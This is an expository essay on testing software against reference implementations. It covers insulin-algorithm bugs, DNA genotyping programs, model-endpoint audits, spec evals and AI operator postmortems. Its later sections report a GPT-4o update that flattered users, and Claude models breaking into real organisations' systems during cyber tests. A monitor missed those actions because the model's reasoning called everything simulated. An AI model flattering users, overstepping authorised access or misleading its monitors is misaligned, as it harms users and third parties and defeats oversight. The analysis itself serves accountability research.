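People who use these systems adjust their settings over weeks and months in response to what the algorithm does. One setting is the insulin sensitivity factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers the user's glucose. Suppose one unit lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and their glucose is 100 mg/dL above target. They need 2 units. If a bug makes the program deliver only 80% of the dose it calculates, they get 1.6 units and their glucose stays high. After a few weeks they lower the setting from 50 to 40. The program now calculates 2.5 units but delivers 2, and their glucose is under control. If a programmer then corrects the bug, the user gets 2.5 units, a quarter more than they need.

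Screven and colleagues therefore sort bugs into three classes by the kind of computation they affect, and treat each class differently.

Factual bugs affect quantities that have an objective definition. Insulin on board is the main example. It is the sum of recent doses, each reduced by the share that the body has already used:

IOB(*t*) = Σ *d*ᵢ · *f*(*t* − *t*ᵢ),

where *d*ᵢ is the dose given at time *t*ᵢ and *f* is the fraction still active after that interval. The researchers correct factual bugs at once, because everything else in the algorithm depends on these numbers.

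Heuristic bugs affect estimates that have no single correct answer, such as the user's current sensitivity or a glucose forecast. For these, the researchers deliberately kept the old behaviour in Swift, including confirmed bugs, except for a few egregious errors. They want to introduce corrections slowly, with simulation and monitoring. Computational bugs are differences in precision, like the rounding example, and the remedy is exact arithmetic except where it is too slow.

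However, a bug's class is not enough to tell whether users have adjusted their settings to compensate for it. Screven and colleagues accept that people may have compensated for a factual bug without knowing it, but argue that such compensation is fragile. Their argument is plausible for the lost pump records, which caused a mismatch in fewer than one iob run in 200, so users are unlikely to have adapted to them. It would be less plausible for a factual bug that shrank every dose by a fifth, as in the example above. Correcting that bug at once could harm the users who had compensated for it best.

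### Simulated patients

Shadow execution can't show what would have happened if the Swift version had controlled treatment. Every glucose reading the Swift version received came from someone being treated by the Javascript version, so its outputs never affected its next input. The researchers used two kinds of simulation to study that scenario.

The first used simglucose, an open-source model of how the body handles glucose and insulin, with 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. To imitate users who have adapted, the researchers first ran each patient for 14 simulated days on the Javascript version. If the patient's glucose was too low more than 4% of the time, they raised the insulin sensitivity setting. They then held the settings constant and ran both versions on the same meals.

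Glucose stayed in the target range 84.9% of the time with either version. The Glycemia Risk Index, a score that combines dangerous highs and lows, was 23.5 for Swift and 23.9 for JavaScript, a difference well within the researchers' margin of 10. The researchers also paired the glucose readings from the two versions at each moment and sorted the pairs into the zones of the Parkes error grid, which grades how clinically serious it would be to mistake one reading for the other. They required at least 99% of pairs to fall into the two mildest zones, and the results met that requirement. Children spent 0.03% of the time in the next zone, where differences are clinically significant.

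The second simulation started from the 100 largest recorded mismatches in iob and the 100 largest in autosens, and ran each forward for 24 hours with 20 sets of real glucose data. These runs also met the 99% threshold, but the Swift and Javascript versions could still differ widely in individual cases. In one, an iob bug led to slightly different histories in the two versions, and a difference of less than 1 mg/dL in one value changed which point the forecasting code used to project a meal's effect. The Swift version forecast a glucose level of 140, while the Javascript version forecast 223. The Javascript version gave a larger dose for a meal that was already wearing off.

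The study supports the claim that the two versions are about equally safe on average in ordinary conditions. Its evidence on rare events is weaker, because a 99% threshold allows larger differences for about 14 minutes a day. The replay method assumes that insulin acts linearly, so it can't predict how the body would respond to a severe low, and simglucose leaves out illness and dehydration. The researchers also imitated adapted users crudely, changing one setting by a fixed rule, whereas real users change several by judgement. Nobody in the study received a dose from the Swift version.

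### Three programs for the same DNA

Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to judge whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample that several people may have touched. The programs report a likelihood ratio,

LR = Pr(*E* | *H*ₚ) / Pr(*E* | *H*_d),

where *E* is the DNA evidence, *H*ₚ is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and *H*_d is the defence's hypothesis that an unknown person did. A ratio above 1 counts towards including the suspect, and a ratio below 1 towards excluding them.

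In a New York case, two commercial programs analysed the same fingernail sample. Both results favoured excluding the defendant, but TrueAllele's figure was in the trillions, while STRmix's was 666, which the laboratory classed as uninformative. In *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020) compared three other programs more systematically. FST was the in-house tool of New York City's medical examiner and contained a hidden function that discarded some data. LRmix and EuroForMix are open-source programs widely used in European laboratories. The researchers ran all three on mixtures that the medical examiner's staff had prepared to validate FST, so they knew whose DNA each mixture contained. This gave about 1,200 results for true contributors and 336,000 for non-contributors.

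On average, every program correctly gave ratios above 1 for contributors and below 1 for non-contributors, but the sizes of the ratios differed. For non-contributors, LRmix's results tended to favor exclusion more than FST's did, and EuroForMix's less. The researchers measured the disagreement with an F statistic, which compares the variation between the programs' averages with the variation within each program's results. F was over 8,000 when every program used its default settings, and fell below 100 after the researchers set LRmix and EuroForMix to match FST as closely as possible.

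Most of the disagreement between the averages thus came from settings, which might not appear in either a description of the algorithm or its source code. One setting is the drop-out rate, the assumed chance that the test fails to detect a piece of DNA that is present. Another, theta, reflects how genetically similar the members of a population are. In LRmix, changing either one alone moved the average result for true contributors from inclusion to exclusion. If an analyst uses a theta suited to a large, diverse population, the program may wrongly include people from a small, isolated one.

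The remaining difference was statistically significant, but with so many results even a trivial difference would be. The F statistic doesn't measure how often two programs would put the same suspect on opposite sides of the line. The averages also leave out tests where a program failed to give a result, which happened especially with FST. Knowing the true contributors shows whether a ratio should be above or below 1, but not whether 100 or 10,000 is the right strength. Matthews and colleagues recommend routinely comparing programs in real cases, and they expect some disagreements to come from errors and others from different but defensible models.

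### What a published algorithm left out

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, often in a simulation, and adjusting it to earn more reward. Two popular methods, TRPO from 2015 and PPO from 2017, both limit how much one training step can change the program's behaviour. PPO does this by "clipping" the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an action, so that pushing the ratio outside a band around 1 gains nothing. Researchers widely credited clipping with PPO's better results.

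In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO's standard code with the paper that introduced the algorithm. They found nine additions that the paper omitted or barely mentioned, such as rescaling the rewards, initializing the weights differently and gradually lowering the learning rate. They then trained simulated robots using PPO and an earlier algorithm, TRPO, each with and without such additions. Each average reward below comes from at least 80 trained agents.

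| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison set PPO with its additions against TRPO without them, and PPO led by 501, 470 and 220 points on the three tasks. When neither method had the additions, PPO trailed by 56 points on the first task and led by only 99 and 88 on the others. The gains credited to the algorithm therefore came largely from details in the code. The choice of algorithm still mattered somewhat. On the Humanoid task, TRPO beat PPO by 224 points when both had the additions, whereas the additions raised PPO's own score by only 132.

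Clipping also failed to enforce its limit in the experiments, where the largest ratios kept exceeding it. The old and new programs are identical at the start of an update, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. That step can move a ratio well past the limit. A version of PPO without clipping often did about as well as the standard one.

The same ratio can go wrong in a different way when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. They commonly use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute the updates. Both load the same weights, so before the first update they should assign the same probability to every token (a word or piece of a word). But if they round numbers differently or add them in a different order, the probabilities differ. A discrepancy of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, multiplies to a factor of about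 2.7 over a thousand tokens. The update then treats the text as if a somewhat different model had written it. In practice many of the discrepancies cancel out. A conformance test can measure what remains by giving both programs the same text and comparing the probabilities.

### Which model an endpoint serves

Most people who use a large language model reach it through an endpoint, an address where their software sends prompts and receives text. The company running the endpoint may have compressed the model to save money, added hidden instructions or substituted a cheaper model. For models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights are public, an auditor can run the original as a reference.

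Counting disagreements doesn't work here, because a language model picks its words partly at random and gives different answers to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask instead whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. They compare two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Their statistic is then

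*D* = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average. If an answer from the endpoint also matches one from the reference in 12 positions on average, *D* is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If it matches in only 9, *D* is 6. To check whether a *D* of 6 is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can split all the answers at random into two groups, compute *D* again, and repeat this many times. The endpoint fails if its original *D* is larger than nearly all the values from the random splits.

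Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had compressed or watermarked themselves. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, but it detected a mild reduction in numerical precision much less often. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies, and 11 failed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Every endpoint at Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that no provider saw the results before publication.

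Later studies suggest that a failure doesn't always mean the model was swapped. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left five models unchanged and added only a system message, the instructions that a provider can place before the user's prompt. When the message was a single space, the Gao test rejected three of the five models. With a customer-service instruction of about 50 tokens, it rejected four. Such additions are common. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official template. Similar changes may have caused some of the 11 failures in 2024. Those endpoints did produce text with a different distribution from the reference, as Gao and colleagues concluded, but this doesn't show that their owners had swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that even a reputable provider's copy of a model could look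 quite distant from another copy because the serving software differed.

Wang and colleagues propose testing whether a model has been changed by recording which tool it picks when several would work equally well, such as three calendar programs. Hidden instructions rarely change that choice. Their test wrongly rejected unchanged models in 1 of 15 trials, compared with 10 of 15 for the Gao test. Of nine commercial endpoints, their test accepted seven and the Gao test accepted one, but nobody outside the companies knows which results were right.

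Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that even when a service does differ from its reference, its output text alone cannot show which part has changed or that the change has made the service worse. Across seven routes to hosted models, they found little relation between their measures of deviation from the reference and accuracy on a test of difficult science questions.

Passing is not conclusive either, because a dishonest provider could send just one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this while allowing for the many settings that honest providers choose. With its threshold raised enough to accept all of those settings, an adapted version of the Gao test never caught a 10% substitution in 200 requests. The same was true of a rival method, which, according to *DiFR* (2025), ranks each answer from the endpoint among many from a local copy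 of the model. *API-TAIL*'s own test adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts individual answers that still look out of place. It caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught none.

When a model's weights are secret, the only reference is the developer's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used it to check "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of the services. For 11 endpoints, a method that identifies models from their answers pointed to a different model from the one advertised.

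All three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash were identified as that model, and the Gao test found no difference on competition mathematics. Yet they scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. In their trials with known substitutions, the Gao test missed 19% of them. Wu and colleagues note that a provider could also recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model.

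### Scores against a written specification

Some developers publish a behaviour specification, a document that sets out how their models should act. Researchers can use it as a reference for a test, but because it is written in ordinary prose, deciding whether an answer complies requires judgement. They usually use another language model to judge the answers.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 20 prompts for each statement. They argued that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own specification when the same model is the judge. By this standard Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%. The gap is hard to interpret because Google's document was a list of 23 rules written in 2022 for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow, rather than for the models tested. The researchers also chose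 prompts to cover a range from easy to hard, so the scores are not rates of compliance in everyday use.

In their most useful finding, Ahmed and colleagues concluded that most models did badly on one statement in OpenAI's specification because of its wording. The statement said that a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When a prompt described an emergency, the models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for it. Training a model to score better on this statement would have made it less helpful in such an emergency.

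*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the company's specification. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. One prompt tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and then a user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if the median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, the highest of six models. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 87%.

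Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. The older models were trained before the current specification existed. The model with the best score was also the grader. The researchers checked the notes against answers that people had labelled, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it, since a model may have the same blind spots when it grades as when it answers. The prompts were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model.

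Results can look much worse in harder situations. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 forum post, reports tests of 16 models on tasks that their makers' usage policies prohibit in some respect. Every model did something its maker forbids, in 2% to 79% of runs depending on the model. Usage policies are mainly rules for customers, so these figures are not directly comparable with scores against a behaviour specification. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they ensure this.

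A specification can also leave cases undecided. Researchers at Anthropic gave twelve models from four developers scenarios that set two values against each other, such as social equity and business effectiveness, and found many cases where the models responded differently. If the specification doesn't rank the two values, neither answer violates it, and scoring the answers against it can't show which one the developer would have wanted.

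### When both programs are wrong

OpenAPS, an older open-source insulin system, runs the same iob algorithm as Trio did. Screven and colleagues found all eight of the bugs they had found in Trio in its code too. A related system, iAPS, has seven of them. Comparing Trio's Javascript version with OpenAPS would not have revealed the missing pump records, because both systems have that bug, and more runs or more users would only have made the match between them look stronger. Bentley's binary search and Java's also used the same faulty formula for the middle position, so a comparison of the two would have missed the bug.

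A tester can reduce this risk by choosing a reference with a different origin. Two other insulin systems, AndroidAPS and Loop, use different iob algorithms, so they are less likely to share Trio's exact mistakes. But some of the differences between their results and Trio's would come from legitimate design choices, as with the DNA programs, and someone would have to separate these from errors.

Screven and colleagues could call the Javascript version's calculation of insulin on board wrong because insulin on board has a definition, and anyone can check the result by adding up the doses in the pump's record. A forecast of how a meal will affect somebody's glucose has no such definition. For that part of the program, they could show that the new version behaves like the old one, but whether the old one forecasts well depends on the people who use it.

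## Operators' own reports of faults in AI services

The insulin researchers could trace a mismatch to a bug because they had recorded the inputs and could run them again. Outsiders who test a commercial AI service see only its answers. The company that runs the service, the operator, also has logs of requests and a dated history of changes. It can undo a change to see whether the fault stops. After a serious fault, some operators publish a postmortem, an account of what went wrong.

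Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, when many people complained that the company's model Claude had got worse. Engineers found three bugs that overlapped in time, all in the software and settings that deliver Claude's answers rather than in the model itself.

### Three bugs in one month

From 5 August, a routing error at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. The company was preparing those servers to let the model take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread work across machines unintentionally sent more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

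About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. So although an average of only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the service was persistently poor for a few people and normal for most. The misrouted share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

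Output corruption began on 25 August, when engineers applied a faulty setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The service then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in a compiler, and it affected how the service picks each word.

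### How the most probable token went missing

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's sampler picks only from the most probable tokens, using just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99.

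Suppose the model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "the" 0.06, "a" 0.035, and everything else together 0.005. The running total is 0.90, then 0.96, then 0.995, so the sampler keeps these three tokens and discards the rest. If a fault removes "Paris", the sampler picks from the remaining tokens and writes "the" about six times in ten.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was set to zero, which should make the sampler always pick that token. They added a workaround but did not find the cause until August 2025. The model computes its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor natively works in 32 bits, so the compiler runs some operations at that precision to save time. As a result, different steps of the sampler could use slightly different values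 for the same probability.

A simplified example shows how this can lose a token. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012 in 32 bits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the 16-bit format can represent only multiples of 1/512, so it rounds this probability to 205/512, or about 0.4004. If one step uses the 32-bit value as the threshold and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value is at least that high, the sampler discards the most probable token.

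The compiler was working as intended, since its option to permit the extra precision is on by default. On 26 August (25 August elsewhere in the postmortem), Anthropic released a rewrite of the sampler that dealt with the mismatch. The engineers thought this had fixed the root cause, so they removed the December workaround.

That exposed a compiler bug. The sampler found the most probable tokens with top-k, an operation that returns the *k* highest values in a list. For speed, Anthropic used an approximate version, which may make mistakes near the bottom of the list, where they hardly matter. But for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. The workaround had accidentally hidden this. Like the settings of insulin users who have adapted to a bug, it compensated for the fault, and removing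 it did the same kind of damage. A proof that the new sampler was correct would not have prevented this if, like most such proofs, it assumed a correct compiler.

The compiler bug was hard to reproduce. It came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, a small model. For Opus 3 they relied on complaints that fitted the bug, and on Sonnet 4 they never reproduced it, but they reversed the change on all three. The company then switched to an exact version of top-k, which turned out to no longer be too slow. Anthropic reports what share of requests the routing error affected but gives no such figure for the compiler bug, so its reach is unclear.

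### Why users noticed and the evaluations did not

Before releasing a change, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try it out, and gave it to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a wrong word halfway through a solution and then corrects itself, a benchmark that scores only the final answer counts this as a success, though a person reading the whole solution would see the error. The scores were also noisy, and a fault in under 1% of requests can easily change an average by less than random variation does. Anthropic also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where requests were going to the wrong servers.

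Users sent real requests through the production routes, often in long sessions, and because routing was sticky, those who met the routing error tended to meet it repeatedly. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. The complaints seemed to contradict one another because the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms and many people had no trouble at all. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers could tell from the complaints that something was wrong, but they needed the change history to find the cause.

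### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Much the same thing happened the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes, which went wrong in different ways.

| Change | In force | What kind of fault it was |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | A design choice that users rejected |
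| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A coding error |
| An instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | An unforeseen interaction |

Claude Code's reasoning effort setting controls how long the model thinks. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, so Anthropic made it the default and explained why in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and after more complaints the company restored high as the default. The program had worked as its designers intended throughout, so comparing it with its design would not have revealed a fault. Usage logs might also have misled Anthropic, because most people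 kept a setting that vocal customers disliked.

The coding error affected Claude's record of its own reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this record in the conversation so that the model can use its reasons for earlier edits on later turns. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after more than an hour therefore has to pay to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that cost, engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned. A bug made Claude Code delete it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was working on a task, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost.

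As the deletions continued, Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance early.

The faulty change had passed all of these checks:

- several code reviews, by people and by automated tools
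- unit tests, which try out small pieces of a program separately
- end-to-end tests of the program as a whole
- automated verification
- everyday use by Anthropic's own staff

The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Two unrelated changes also made it hard to reproduce. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside Anthropic. The other, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause.

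Afterwards, Anthropic gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but missed it when it used Opus 4.6. This supports Montfort's view that a patient reader can work out what a program does, since the bug was there in the text. The support is modest because the engineers already knew which change to submit. A fairer test would mix in many harmless changes and count the false alarms.

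Because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, Anthropic added a line to the instructions that Claude Code sends to the model, limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the line in place. Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions. Someone reading the line could predict that it would shorten the answers but would be unlikely to predict that it would make the code worse.

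The instruction is the weakest of Anthropic's three explanations. With enough evaluations, one will probably fall by chance, and Anthropic gives no margin of error, although the drop is more credible because both models showed it. The instruction was also in force for only four days, so it can't explain any complaint made in March. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes affected people who had updated the program. If the changes were the full explanation, complaints about new sessions should have dipped that week, but Anthropic did not publish the daily counts needed to check this.

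Customers had heard other explanations first. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, answered one detailed complaint by saying that a change hiding Claude's reasoning from the screen was "UI-only" and did not affect the thinking. That may have been true, but the answers could still have been worse for another reason. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some users felt the company had been "gaslighting" them. Many suspected that it was rationing computing power because of a shortage. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes. Both statements can be true, because the lower effort setting and the deletion of old reasoning were meant to save time or money, and a list of bugs doesn't show how badly Anthropic needed the savings.

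Outside measurements didn't establish how bad the decline was. The head of one security firm told Nolan that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of its test tasks, almost the same as the 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two firms measured different things, and neither figure isolates the effect of the changes Anthropic blamed.

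### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

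OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Someone shows the model a poor business plan, and it could give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.3 and 0.8. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

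frank: 0.7 − 0.4*w*
flattering: 0.4 + 0.4*w*.

The frank answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.375. Above that, training favours flattery. If *w* starts at 0, either of two changes that each add 0.2 leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI reports a similar pattern, in which each of its changes had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

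Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

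The A/B test may have measured users' reactions accurately, but its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model trained on users' approval will tend to do well in a test of users' approval, just as two insulin programs with the same bug will agree with each other. OpenAI's published specification for model behaviour provided a standard that was not based on users' approval. It discourages sycophancy, but nobody had turned that clause into a test that could stop a release.

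*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *The New York Times*, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and its account differs from the company's. OpenAI had written that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily with the new version. OpenAI's account mentions only "usage patterns", in a general list of what such tests measure.

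OpenAI had also announced that it had returned users to a version with more balanced responses. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was the late March update, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about the last couple of updates, not just the latest. The company kept the March version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. The restored version may well have been more balanced than the one it replaced, but readers of the postmortem would have thought the problem was solved.

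The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. OpenAI stored the conversations, but at the time it was searching them for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of distress. A collection of cases cannot show how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

### Tests with an open connection

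AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, so that they know what safeguards to add before release. In one kind of test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve information from another machine on a closed network. In some of Anthropic's tests, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. Neither company knew this. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

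The lack of an internet connection was a precondition in Hoare's sense, because Anthropic ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which was safe only if they could reach nothing outside the test. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its single layer of defence. It now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase restrictions as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a wrong setting makes the claim false.

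Anthropic published three explanations in six weeks for incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents known by then as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in how the models were disposed to act). It said the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because the prompt had misinformed them. On 31 August, the company added two problems with the models' behaviour to its explanation. On 9 September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the claim about what the models had believed. Anthropic said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions solely from the models' repeated references to a simulation in their written reasoning.

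By September the researchers had read the logs and also restarted models from points in the recorded runs, with some of the evidence changed. When they gave Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief that its surroundings weren't real had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have changed them more. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack, it went ahead much less often. The two models therefore attacked real systems during tests for different reasons, although their log entries were similar.

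A third model, used only for internal research, had stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In July this was grounds for "cautious optimism", because the model was the newest of the three. But it continued the attack in most of the September reruns, so the outcome of the single original run may have been luck.

Anthropic's software for reviewing logs could make the same mistake as its staff. One monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left just the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning contained repeated statements that everything was simulated, which had led the monitor to treat the actions as permitted.

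In its July review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, it found runs with internet access that its search had missed, and one of them contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. The day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected two details, including the number of neighbouring systems one model had entered, which it changed from several to one.

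The September assessment also disclosed that Anthropic had earlier trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with exercises designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks in which the model earned reward only by accepting failure. The other was trained without them and scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, though within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. As with GPT-4o, people's preference for a version outweighed a weak sign of a problem with it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake.

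Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes the incidents would not have occurred on properly isolated machines. It also holds that a model should behave acceptably when isolation fails. The two views are compatible, but the July account mainly covered the configuration error, which reflected less badly on the models.

### Choosing what to publish

Only someone inside Anthropic could have reported that engineers removed an old workaround in August 2025, or that the company chose the version of Mythos 5 with less alignment training. Both facts embarrass the company, which makes them easier to believe. Statements about motive are harder to assess. In the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic said that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load. This may be true, but readers have only the company's word for it.

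Anthropic also wrote there that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. The service postmortems followed loud complaints, so the faults they describe are probably not representative of all faults. A company that publishes several postmortems is not necessarily less reliable than a competitor that publishes none.

Operators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described some less serious incidents without naming the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal impact, but outsiders can't easily check this.

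Independent reviewers can help, but what they can publish depends partly on their contracts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published a few weeks later, METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that the evidence exists.

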